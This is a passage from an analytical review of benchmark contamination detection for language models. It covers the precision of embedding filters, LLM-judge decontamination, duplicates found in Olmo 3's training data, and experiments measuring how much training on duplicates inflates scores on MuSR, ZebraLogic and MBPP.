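Half the pairs in those tests were duplicates, but almost none are in real training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the closest 0.1 percent of matches were duplicates, and so estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem (0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004).

Take 10,000 training items, of which 4 duplicate a given test item. Suppose a filter catches 3 of the 4 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. That is about 10 of the other 9,996 items, so the filter raises 13 flags and only 3 are right. Its recall is 75 percent and its precision is 23 percent, even though it makes a mistake on only one unrelated item in a thousand. In general,

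precision = R × D / (R × D + F × (M − D))

where M is the number of training items, D the number of duplicates among them, R the recall and F the share of other items that the filter wrongly flags.

In a larger corpus, precision depends on whether the number of duplicates grows with the corpus. Simple exercises like those in MBPP are common, and if their duplicates stay at 4 in 10,000, precision stays at 23 percent while the number of flags to check grows. An unusual problem may have only a handful of duplicates even in a very large corpus. The next table holds the number of duplicates caught at 3 and the false-alarm rate at 0.1 percent.

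| Training items | Duplicates caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 3 | 100 | 2.9% |
| 1 million | 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 350 million | 3 | 350,000 | 0.0009% |

The last row is close to a real case. Spiesberger and colleagues compared each test item with about 350 million texts and found only a few duplicates per CodeForces problem on average. There may be more, since the judge checked at most 100 matches from each training dataset. For half of its flags to be correct at that scale, a filter that catches three duplicates could wrongly flag only about one text in 100 million.

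A small test set cannot measure very low error rates. The multilingual model raised no false alarms in 100 random sociology pairs, but by the statistical "rule of three" its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 percent. At that rate, comparing one test question with 10,000 training items would produce about 300 false alarms.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend replacing similarity thresholds with a small open model trained to recognise duplicates, but the same arithmetic applies. Their first version for MBPP found 125 of 140 duplicates in a validation set and wrongly flagged 3 of 420 other pairs, a precision of 97.7 percent. If duplicates made up 4 in 10,000 pairs and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would find 3 or 4 duplicates per 10,000 pairs and raise about 71 false alarms, a precision of about 5 percent. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the other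 pairs in the validation set had already come through an embedding search and were harder to classify than random ones. Still, it suggests running such a classifier after an embedding search, on a short list of candidates in which duplicates are more common.

For real datasets, Weerawardhena and colleagues report the share of each benchmark's items that had a match by embedding similarity, and the share that still had one after an LLM judge checked the matches.

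| Training data | Benchmark | Items with a match | Items confirmed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Reasoning | CTIBench-RCM | 91.5% | 74.9% |
| Tülu 3 | HumanEval | 100% | 46.3% |
| Tülu 3 | GSM8K | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenOrca | GSM8K | 90.6% | 0.8% |
| Alpaca | GSM8K | 11.6% | 0.1% |

Primus-Reasoning was built from CTIBench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, so nearly everything in it was a real match and the judge confirmed most of the flags. In the Tülu 3 data, the embedding check alone flagged 83 percent of GSM8K as contaminated, but the judge confirmed about one in nineteen of those flags. The judge reviewed only a subset of the matches, so the confirmed figures may be too low.

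Size probably contributes to the gap between the last two rows. OpenOrca has roughly four million examples and Alpaca about 50,000, so each test item has far more chances of matching something in OpenOrca. The mix of subjects matters too. Open-Platypus is smaller than Alpaca, yet 63.5 percent of GSM8K items had a match in it. It includes problems from the MATH benchmark, so it contains a lot of text that resembles GSM8K.

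The size of the benchmark has a similar effect when a developer cleans a training set. If each comparison has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a training item compared with 1,000 test questions has a 63 percent chance of at least one. In practice the errors cluster on certain items, so the filter would wrongly flag fewer items than this suggests. Benchmark size still complicates one of Ubukata's comparisons. The filter removed 102 samples for their similarity to MMLU-Pro and none for their similarity to GPQA-Diamond, and the paper presents the zero as confirmation of extreme separation between the training data and GPQA-Diamond. But MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions and GPQA-Diamond has 198, so we should expect more matches with MMLU-Pro even if the training data is equally distant from both in subject.

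### Averages, peaks and tails

Contamination consists of a few very close pairs, which summary figures for a whole dataset can hide. Suppose a developer scores each of 10,000 training questions against its nearest test question, and the average similarity is 0.24. If ten of the training questions were near-copies scoring 0.95, replacing them with ordinary questions would lower the average by less than 0.001. An average over all possible pairs would change even less, because each near-copy resembles only one test question.

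*Lost in the Noise* claims that no samples in its training set, NoisyInstruct, overlap with or closely resemble those in its benchmark, NoisyBench, because all their sources differ. But two sources can contain the same problem. NoisyBench includes questions from AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, while NoisyInstruct starts from a general post-training dataset released by NVIDIA. Chang and colleagues found AIME problems in public fine-tuning data of this kind. *Lost in the Noise* does report checking its generated hints and distractors for similarity with NoisyBench, and comparing individual items gives better evidence than showing that the sources differ.

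The peak of a similarity distribution, like an average, describes typical samples and can hide a few close matches. Ubukata's similarity scores peak at about 0.35 for MMLU-Pro and 0.15 for GPQA-Diamond, and Ubukata takes these low values as confirmation that the training subjects are well separated from the benchmarks. The peaks do show that a typical sample is not close to a test question, but 102 samples still scored above 0.55 against MMLU-Pro. No sample scored above 0.55 against GPQA-Diamond, which is more useful evidence because it concerns the closest pairs. This rules out duplicates that all-mpnet-base-v2 would score above 0.55, but it is unknown how many duplicates would score that high.

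Spiesberger and colleagues made a stronger case against contamination for MuSR, a benchmark that tests reasoning about long stories, including murder mysteries. The highest similarity between its items and the training data was only about 0.4. They also read the closest matches and found no duplicates, or even problems of the same kind.

A low maximum similarity score is convincing only if real duplicates would have scored higher. A developer can check this by rewriting some test items and measuring how similar the new versions are to the originals. Spiesberger and colleagues did this for MuSR, MBPP and CodeForces, and in most cases cosine similarity separated the rewritten pairs better than measures of shared words. If a developer reported the scores of known duplicates next to the highest scores in the training data, readers could see whether the threshold falls between them.

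## What should be done with borderline items?

A borderline item is a training item whose similarity score is too close to the threshold to show, on its own, whether the item duplicates a test item. There can be many of them. On the calibration curve for MBPP and CodeForces, duplicates and ordinary items both appear at cosine similarities of about 0.4 and above. The developer has four main options.

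| Option | Main cost | Works best when |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everything above a low cut-off | Harmless training data | Replacement data is cheap |
| Send a band of scores to an LLM judge | Judge calls, plus the judge's own errors | There are thousands of candidates |
| Inspect the pairs by hand | Expert time | There are at most a few hundred candidates |
| Keep the items and report scores with and without the affected test items | The model stays contaminated | Training has already finished |

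Removing all borderline items is sometimes right. If leaving in one duplicate does r times as much harm as losing one harmless item, removing an item is better whenever the chance that it is a duplicate exceeds 1 / (1 + r), which is 10 percent when r = 9. In practice r is a guess, but it is higher for synthetic data that a teacher model can replace overnight than for a small set of expert-written solutions.

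Training on borderline items that are not duplicates does not seem to raise benchmark scores much, so removing them does little to protect those scores. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the training items closest to MuSR, none of which were duplicates. Accuracy on MuSR went from 66.0 percent to 68.6 or 65.3 percent, depending on which dataset the items came from. In the same experiment on MBPP, accuracy went from 46.4 to 48.8 percent, with a standard error of more than 3 points.

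### Removing training items or test items

Deleting a training item changes the model, so the developer has to do it before training. Wrongly deleting one loses a single example out of thousands or millions. Anyone can delete a test item after training, which changes only the measurement, but benchmarks are small, so mistakes add up quickly.

Weerawardhena and colleagues used an embedding check to compare test items with the Tülu 3 data. Dropping every item the check flagged would leave about 224 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems and none of HumanEval's 164. For a model that solves 75 percent of GSM8K, the standard error would grow from 1.2 to 2.9 points. Dropping only the items that the judge confirmed would leave about 1,261 GSM8K problems and hardly change the standard error.

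Removing test items also makes models harder to compare. Two models with different training data would lose different problems, so their scores would come from different tests.

### Retrieve, then judge

The usual way to settle borderline items in bulk is the "LLM decontaminator", which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023.

1. Embed the training items and the test items with the same model.
2. For each test item, retrieve the k training items with the highest cosine similarity.
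3. Insert the test item and one retrieved item into a fixed prompt, and ask a strong language model whether the training item is a rewording of the test item.
4. Record the pair if the answer is "True", and repeat for the other retrieved items.
5. Remove the recorded items from the training data.

The method has no similarity threshold. It sends the judge the k nearest items, whether they score 0.9 or 0.3, and leaves out all others, so a developer may need to repeat the search after each round of removals.

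The number of judge calls is k times the number of test items, so a deeper search requires more calls. Spiesberger and colleagues took 100 candidates for each of 468 CodeForces problems from each of five training datasets, for a total of 234,000 pairs. A developer using the same embedding model could make fewer calls by skipping pairs with a similarity below about 0.35, where duplicates were very rare.

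For CodeForces, the prompt told their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to check that the training text was a complete problem, look for verbatim copying, strip away the story, identify the key insight, and only then compare. The judge returned a verdict, a confidence score, an explanation and a label for the relationship. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then reviewed the flagged pairs. It received the first judge's explanation, along with a warning that it might be wrong.

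### Which relationships count as duplication

The next table gives the six labels. In its examples, the test task is to check whether two lists share at least one element. The "subset" example is a real match from the Olmo 3 data, and the others are illustrations.

| Label | Relationship | Example of a training task | Duplicate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nearly identical wording | The same task with a word changed | Yes |
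| Equivalent | Same task, different wording | Check whether two arrays have a value in common | Yes |
| Subset | The test task is part of a harder training task | Return all the elements that two lists share | Yes |
| Superset | The training task is only part of the test task | Check whether one list contains a given value | No |
| Related (CodeForces only) | A shared technique or insight | Count the distinct values in a list | No |
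| Unrelated | Different tasks | Reverse a list | No |

"Subset" and "superset" describe the test task relative to the training task, which is easy to get backwards. A harder training task counts because learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, if the test task is to check whether two lists share any elements, a training program that returns all the shared elements also solves it, but one that looks for a single value in one list solves only part of it.

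A CodeForces problem about a birthday cake shows the same asymmetry. The cake is a regular polygon with n corners, and Bessie has marked x of them. She makes straight, non-crossing cuts between marked corners, and the task is to find the largest possible number of triangular pieces. In the test version, the solver can't mark any more corners. The training data contains the hard version, in which the solver may mark up to y more.

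If a cake has eight corners and Bessie has marked 1, 2, 5 and 6, the marked corners form a quadrilateral, which one cut divides into two triangles. In general, x marked corners give x − 2 triangles, plus one more wherever exactly one unmarked corner lies between two neighbouring marked ones. Here the unmarked corners come in pairs (3 and 4, 7 and 8), so there are no extra triangles and the answer is 2.

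The hard version also requires a rule for placing the new marks. Each new mark in a gap of two or more corners can add two triangles, and the mark that completes an odd-sized gap adds a third, so it is best to complete the smallest odd gaps first. For this cake, one new mark gives 4 triangles and two give 6. With y = 0 the hard version becomes the easy one, so any correct program for the hard version also solves the test problem without modification. A program for the easy version lacks the rule for placing new marks. If the test contained the hard version and the training data the easy one, the label would be "superset" and the pair would not count.

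The solution given for this training item is wrong. It counts every gap that contains an unmarked corner, whatever the gap's size, so with y = 0 it would return 4 for this cake instead of 2. A model that learned to imitate it could learn the wrong formula. A duplicate label is therefore good evidence that the problem leaked, but weaker evidence that a correct solution did.

The line between "subset" and "related" is less firm than the table suggests. The CodeForces prompt asks whether seeing the training problem could help with the test problem, and the second judge looks for significant insight into a major part of the test problem. Both conditions are weaker than requiring the training problem to be enough to solve the test problem, so some CodeForces pairs that passed might fail that stricter definition.

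### How reliable the judge is

Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand and ran the first judge ten times on each. They report the consistency of its labels as Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the observed rate of agreement and C is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.78 for CodeForces and 0.904 for MBPP. If the six CodeForces labels were equally common, C would be 1/6, and a kappa of 0.78 would mean that two runs agreed on about 82 percent of pairs. These figures measure only how consistently the judge labels pairs, so a judge that made the same mistakes in every run would still score 1.

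The comparison with human labels is more informative. The judge accepted at least 96 percent of the pairs that the researchers labelled exact or equivalent, and at most 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates. But it missed 30.4 percent of the subset pairs in CodeForces and 16.5 percent in MBPP. The CodeForces figure is 7 of 23 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 51 percent. The judge classified four of those seven as "related", and the prompts are vaguest about the boundary between "subset" and "related".

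As with a similarity filter, false alarms matter more when duplicates are rare. Suppose the judge catches 85 percent of duplicates and wrongly flags up to 5.5 percent of other pairs. If 30 percent of 10,000 pairs were duplicates, it would find 2,550 of them and wrongly flag up to 385 other pairs. If only 1 percent were duplicates, it would find 85 and wrongly flag up to 545. A judge is therefore most useful in the middle of the similarity range, and a second check becomes more important at lower similarity, where duplicates are rarer.

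Large judges are expensive to run on a whole corpus, so Spiesberger and colleagues also trained two smaller open models on the judge's labels. The CodeForces classifier is gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned on 13,398 labelled pairs, 9 percent of them duplicates. On 512 held-out pairs, it found 107 of 128 duplicates and raised 3 false alarms, for a precision of 97.3 percent and a recall of 83.6 percent. The MBPP classifier had similar precision and somewhat higher recall, at 89.3 percent.

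Since these classifiers were trained on the judge's labels, they probably miss the same kinds of pairs it does. If the judge catches 69.6 percent of subset pairs and the CodeForces classifier recovers 83.6 percent of those, the classifier finds only about 58 percent of all subset pairs.

### Score bands and human inspection

A developer who can't judge every candidate can audit a sample from each band of scores. Weerawardhena and colleagues did this for their cybersecurity model, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, by giving an LLM judge a subset of the high-scoring matches and comparing bands such as 0.75 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.9. The judge rejected a non-trivial portion of the borderline matches. They don't report the rejection rate for each band, so other developers can't tell how much a cut-off of 0.8 improved on 0.75. A modest sample would have been enough for a rough estimate. If 30 of 100 sampled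 pairs are duplicates, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points.

For IronLLM, Yang, Jiao and colleagues followed the LLM judge with human inspection and counted a pair as contaminated only if both the meaning and the evaluation target matched. If the test question asks how much Janet earns from her ducks' eggs, a training question that asks how many eggs she sells would presumably fail the second condition.

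They also excluded related examples that someone had constructed independently of the benchmark. This definition of contamination is narrower than the one Spiesberger and colleagues use, which applies regardless of where an item came from. The narrower definition makes sense for finding copied test items, but the broader one is better for judging whether a score is inflated, since a model can learn the same solution from a coincidental duplicate.

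Sometimes two items look alike because they share a template. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *InfiMed-ORBIT* with HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations in which each case has a prompt and a rubric (a list of criteria for grading the answer). They tested their model on the 1,000 cases of HealthBench-Hard and used the rubrics of other HealthBench cases as examples for generating training rubrics, so they needed to know whether any of those other cases duplicated a test case.

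They measured how similar each of the other cases' prompts was to the closest prompt in the Hard set, and did the same for the rubrics. Their joint test flags a case only if the prompt similarity is at least 0.90 and the rubric similarity is at least 0.80. A copied case should meet both cut-offs, while a new conversation graded with a familiar template should meet only the rubric cut-off. Many rubrics were very similar across the two sets, but only a few cases met both cut-offs. Rubrics also resembled each other within each set, which supports the explanation that they share templates.

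The joint test can miss some contamination. Wang and colleagues compared runs of three to five characters rather than embeddings, so a paraphrased conversation could easily score below 0.90. The test would also miss a copied conversation with a new rubric, although they report prompt similarity separately, and few prompts scored that high. They rightly conclude only that the model generalises to new prompts within a familiar rubric framework, and caution that it may not generalise to entirely new rubrics.

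### Scores with and without the affected items

If the model is already trained, a developer can score it on the whole benchmark and again without the contaminated test items. Yang, Jiao and colleagues did this for IronLLM on eight benchmarks. Its score fell from 78.6 to 76.9 on GSM8K and rose from 45.0 to 47.3 on MBPP. The other six changes were between −0.6 and +1.0. The researchers concluded that contamination had little effect on their results.

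The size of such a change depends on how many items they removed, which their table of results omits. If a share c of the items is contaminated, S is the full score, B is the score on the clean items and A is the score on the contaminated ones, then

A − B = (S − B) / c

A small difference between the overall score, S, and the score on clean items, B, can hide a large gap between contaminated and clean items. For GSM8K, S − B is 1.7 points. If a tenth of the items were contaminated, the model solved 93.9 percent of them, 17 points above its score on the clean ones. The contaminated share, c, must have been at least about 7 percent, because the score on contaminated items, A, can't exceed 100 percent.

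Even the gap doesn't measure the effect of contamination directly, because the contaminated items may have been easier or harder to begin with. If they were harder, that could explain why the MBPP score rose when they were removed.

The clean items may also have benefited from the leak. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MuSR, accuracy rose from 66.0 percent to 87.9 percent on the copied half and 87.3 percent on the other half. Removing the copied half from the benchmark would have lowered the overall score by only 0.3 points, even though the leak had raised it by more than 20.

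### A guarantee about the items that remain

The methods so far don't limit how many contaminated test items survive the filter. *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter called FTD that sets such a limit by controlling the false discovery rate. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) defines this rate in the standard way, as the expected value of the false discovery proportion. That proportion is the number of wrong selections divided by the total, or 0 if nothing is selected.

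FTD keeps the test items it judges clean and holds the false discovery rate, the expected share of contaminated items among those kept, below a limit the user sets, such as 10 percent. It combines several detectors that look for signs that a model has seen an item, and it adjusts the weight of each. It therefore suits models whose training data is secret, where an embedding search is impossible.

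The guarantee holds only on average. If FTD keeps 500 items under a 10 percent limit, the expected contaminated share is below 10 percent, but a particular run could still keep 80 contaminated items. The limit also doesn't ensure that the filter finds most of the contamination. If 100 of 1,000 test items are contaminated, the filter can keep all 1,000 and still meet a 10 percent limit.

The limit applies to items and only indirectly to the score. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of clean items and every contaminated one. If 10 percent of the kept items are contaminated, it scores 64 percent, 4 points too high. The error could be larger if the leak also improved performance on the clean items, as it did for MuSR. The limit also misses paraphrases if "contaminated" means only that the test item itself was in the training data, because an item with only a paraphrase there counts as clean.

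Guarantees of this kind also depend on assumptions about the detectors and the data. In *A Statistical Approach for Controlled Training Data Detection*, Hu, Wang and colleagues built an earlier detector around knockoffs, which are synthetic stand-ins for the original items. In knockoff methods generally, an item the model has never seen should be as likely to score below its stand-in as above it. If 100 originals outscore their stand-ins by a wide margin and 5 stand-ins outscore their originals by as much, about 5 of the 100 probably did so by chance. But stand-ins written by a language model may differ in style from human-written questions, which would make the comparison unfair. In *High-Power Training Data Identification with Provable Statistical Guarantees*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier method that controls false discoveries for relying on strong assumptions that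 are easily violated.

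## What do the filters miss, and how much does it raise scores?

Finding what a filter misses requires searching the filtered data again with a better method. Outsiders can rarely do this because few developers publish their training data. The Olmo team did, so Spiesberger and colleagues searched it for semantic duplicates. They then trained models on such duplicates to measure how much scores rise.

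### What remained in Olmo 3's data

The Olmo team had filtered its midtraining data with decon, a string-matching tool. As Ettinger and colleagues describe it, decon takes n-grams from each training document at regular intervals and looks for them in the benchmarks. If one matches, decon extends the match in both directions, counts the neighbouring n-grams that also match, and removes the document if the count exceeds a threshold. Sampling at intervals saves time because most documents never reach the second step. Decon misses thorough paraphrases because none of their sampled n-grams match the benchmark.

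The first version of decon had trouble even with ordinary copies. It missed SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark, because of a preprocessing error, and it mishandled DROP, where a short question follows a long passage. The team then changed the tool to match questions, answers and passages separately.

The team building the base model focused its decontamination on midtraining and the long-context stage after it, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come even later, so the same reasoning applies more strongly to their data.

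Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem they checked and for 75.9 percent of the 468 CodeForces problems. For 90 percent of the MBPP problems, the single nearest training item was a duplicate. Each of the five training datasets, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, contained duplicates of problems from both benchmarks. The true share for CodeForces is probably higher, because the search covered only a sample of the pretraining data. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, an intermediate version of the same paper, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) also report that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates.

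No standard decontamination method removed more than 6.5 percent of the confirmed pairs. All the methods together removed 10.87 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.57 percent of the MBPP pairs. The test somewhat understates what string matching can catch, because decon had already been run on part of the data and had presumably removed the easy cases. The result is still relevant to a developer who has run a string filter and wants to know what it missed.

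Most developers seem to rely on string matching to find contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the decontamination procedures in nine model reports, from GPT-3 in 2020 to Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Every method that the reports describe in any detail compares strings, and the n-gram lengths they give range from 10 to 20 tokens. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a semantic check, and it doesn't name the method. Reports for newer models often don't describe decontamination or refer readers to an older report.

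### What the duplicates look like

A figure such as 75.9 percent depends heavily on what counts as a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to sort all 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs and a sample of 1,200 MBPP pairs by type of duplication.

| Form of duplication | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
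| Translated into another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Translated into another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| The complementary problem, solved by the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general problem that includes the test problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem statement with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Translations can be inexact. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a sphere, and its match in the pretraining data is a C-style function that multiplies (4/3), π and the cube of the radius. In C, dividing the integer 4 by the integer 3 gives 1, so for a radius of 3 the function returns 84.8 instead of 113.1. The judge labelled the pair "equivalent", which is fair in that the function is meant to solve the same task, although its code returns the wrong volume.

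The last row of the table is the most contentious. Another MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. The judge matched it with a training item about finding the largest sum of any unbroken run in a list of integers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the two problems are the same. The string 10010001 becomes −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1. Its best run is the substring 001000, which has five 0s and one 1, for a difference of 4. The standard program for either problem keeps a running total and resets it when it drops below zero.

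A model that has learned the list problem still has to think of the substitution. Many people would call that reasoning and consider knowing a textbook algorithm a normal part of programming. Others would say the benchmark was supposed to test whether the model could devise the method. Both views are reasonable, but they lead to different estimates of how contaminated CodeForces is.

A stricter count would include only near copies, rewordings and translations. These make up 27.1 percent of the CodeForces pairs, or about 312. If each belonged to a different problem, they would cover two thirds of the benchmark. Some problems probably have several, so the true share is likely to be well below two thirds, but still substantial.

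### The ZebraLogic case

The ZebraLogic duplicates are exact, so they raise no such doubts. The benchmark has 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house and owns which pet. Spiesberger and colleagues examined the ten nearest training items for each puzzle and found that the reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5 percent of the puzzles, with solutions. The share was at least 70 percent among puzzles with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger.

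Ettinger and colleagues published scores for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model after each stage of post-training, so we can check them for the effect. The next table compares ZebraLogic with the other two benchmarks they list under reasoning and with two mathematics benchmarks.

| Benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
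| ZebraLogic | 18.0 | 28.4 | 32.9 |
| BigBenchHard | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| AGI Eval English | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.4 |
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |

Spiesberger and colleagues found no ZebraLogic duplicates in the preference data, so they credit better logical reasoning in general for the rise from 18.0 to 28.4. They think training on the puzzles themselves likely caused the further rise to 32.9.

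Preference training raised every score in the table, so the other rows give some support to their reading of the first step. But elicitation or a change in answer format could also have raised all the scores, and the absence of duplicates doesn't rule out either explanation.

The evidence on the second step is mixed. During reinforcement learning, scores rose by 4.5 points on ZebraLogic but only 1.9 on BigBenchHard and 0.4 on AGI Eval, as one would expect if the leak helped. But they also rose by 12.1 points on AIME 2025 and 7.7 on MATH, so reinforcement learning was clearly improving some kinds of problem-solving, and the ZebraLogic gain could have happened without any leak.

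If the leak caused the whole rise, and scores rose only on the copied puzzles, the model improved by about 9 points on those (4.5 / 0.495). That is small for puzzles that were in the training data word for word. Separate scores for the copied and uncopied puzzles would help, although the copied ones tend to be larger and therefore harder. The cleanest test would be to repeat the reinforcement learning without the puzzles.

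### An earlier audit

Yang and colleagues, using GPT-4 as the judge, had already found many reworded benchmark problems in the public datasets of 2023. They searched samples of three large code collections and found rewordings of 18.9 percent of HumanEval in The Stack, 15.9 percent in StarCoder-Data and 8.5 percent in RedPajama. MathInstruct, a fine-tuning dataset, contained rewordings of 15.4 percent of the MATH test set. For MMLU, they found rewordings of only 0.5 percent of the benchmark in each of the two fine-tuning datasets they searched.

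They also measured how far rewordings could push a score if a developer trained on a reworded version of every test item.

| Model and benchmark | Before | Trained on rewordings | Trained on the test set itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 100 |
| CodeLlama 13B, HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 100 |

For MMLU, the rewording covered both the questions and the answer options. Rewording only the questions gave a score of 89.9. Translations also raised scores, though less for code. Chinese versions of the full MMLU questions brought the score to 80.9, and solutions in C brought HumanEval to 48.2.

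These results are now of historical interest, and they describe an extreme case. The MMLU models trained on the reworded test set 16 times, which no real developer would do by accident. The experiment also didn't hold back any test items, so we can't tell whether the models had memorised particular answers or had learned something that would help with other questions in the same benchmark.

### Training on half a benchmark

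Spiesberger and colleagues designed their training experiments to answer that question. They split each benchmark in two, fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half (the "seen" half), and tested it on both halves and on a control benchmark that measures a related ability. If the model only memorises answers, its score should rise on the seen half but not on the unseen half. If its reasoning improves, all three scores should rise.

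For each benchmark they compared exact copies with semantic duplicates that they generated themselves.

- MuSR's murder mysteries ask which of two suspects is guilty. Each story comes from a tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity. The researchers generated a new story from the same tree, or first changed one or all of the branches that don't affect the answer.
- For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues, or replaced whole categories, such as colours with shapes.
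- For MBPP, they paraphrased the task descriptions and wrote alternative Python solutions, which they checked with the benchmark's tests.

A teacher model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the reasoning for the training items. For comparison, the researchers also trained on the non-duplicate items in Olmo 3's post-training data that were closest to the benchmark by cosine similarity. The table gives accuracy in percent.

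| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | 66.0 on all items | – | 28.3 (TrueDetective) |
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| MuSR | Closest non-duplicates | 65.3 to 68.6 on all items | – | 25.1 to 26.7 |
| ZebraLogic | None | 36.9 on all items | – | 50.1 (ARC Challenge) |
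| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Shuffled, substituted and paraphrased | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Closest non-duplicates | 22.9 on all items | – | – |
| MBPP | None | 46.4 on all items | – | 55.3 (HumanEval) |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
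| MBPP | Closest non-duplicates | 48.8 on all items | – | 53.1 |

On MuSR, training on new stories built from the same facts raised accuracy by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves of the benchmark, as much as training on exact copies did. Memorised answers can't explain the rise on the unseen half, because the model never saw those stories in any form. Accuracy on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, hardly changed.

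Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning generalization that extends only to semantic duplicates and other items from the same distribution, such as the rest of the benchmark. The model has learned something real, but it is specific to this kind of problem. In a murder mystery, for example, it might learn to check each suspect for means, motive and opportunity in a fixed order. In Angulo and colleagues' scheme, this would be distributional contamination.

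Comparing the students with their teachers supports that interpretation. Opus 4.5 solves 91.6 percent of the MuSR mysteries, and students trained for three passes on its reasoning about exact duplicates reached 87.1 percent. When GPT-4.1 mini, which solves 84.0 percent, wrote the reasoning instead, the students reached 82.5 percent. In both cases the students ended slightly below their teacher, as if they had learned its method for this type of story. These results also mean that the 20 points measure the effect of duplicates together with good worked solutions. Duplicates with poor solutions, or none, might raise scores less.

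### Where the pattern is weaker

On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half, but semantic duplicates hardly helped. Puzzles that had been through all three changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves, even though they were logically identical to test items. Replacing colours with shapes also changes the teacher's written reasoning, and in the intermediate version, Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that all three changes together take the training data too far from the test.

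Some of the "unseen" half of ZebraLogic was also familiar to Olmo 3 Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning on about half of the benchmark, unless the experiment used a corrected version. MBPP has a similar flaw, since every problem in it has duplicates in Olmo 3's data. Only MuSR, for which the search found no duplicates, gives a clean comparison between seen and unseen items.

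On MBPP, exact copies raised the score on the seen half by 16.6 points and on the unseen half by only 2.4, which looks like memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised the scores by 8.7 and 7.2 points. These differences are uncertain because the halves were not equally hard: Spiesberger and colleagues note in the first version of their paper that the untrained model scored about 6 points higher on the unseen half. If it scored 43.4 on the seen half and 49.4 on the unseen half, semantic duplicates raised those scores by 11.7 and 4.2 points, and exact copies did not raise the unseen half's score.

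The control result for MBPP does not fit the pattern. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems, the model's score on HumanEval, the control benchmark, rose from 55.3 to 67.0 percent, a larger rise than on MBPP itself. Under the experiment's design, such a rise would indicate a real improvement in programming. The intermediate version of the paper suggests that the duplicates were varied enough to require some generalization, but the current version no longer includes this explanation.

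The rise could also have other explanations. Both benchmarks consist of short Python tasks, so some MBPP problems may be close to HumanEval ones. The training solutions also had an explanatory comment above each line of code, and writing such comments might help a model on any short program. The rise could also be chance, since it is about 2.2 standard errors and was one of more than a dozen control scores that could have moved by luck. Whatever the reason, gains after training on benchmark duplicates are not always confined to that benchmark.

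The two control scores that stayed flat are weaker evidence than they seem. TrueDetective is much harder for Olmo 3 than MuSR, and each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so a modest improvement could go unnoticed. ARC Challenge consists of school science questions, which have little in common with logic grids, so a model could become much better at logic puzzles in general without scoring higher on ARC Challenge.

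### A more realistic dose

In the experiments so far, the model trained on little except duplicates, but in real training data they are mixed with much other text. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a proportion of duplicates based on their estimate for MBPP, about 4 for each problem per 10,000 training examples.

They started from three base models, which had not yet been fine-tuned. The clean run used 10,000 examples from Olmo's fine-tuning data. The contaminated run replaced 500 of these with semantic duplicates of MuSR stories, four for each of the 125 stories in the seen half. A third run used 500 exact duplicates instead. Each model went through its data ten times, and the researchers tested it with 20 attempts at every question.

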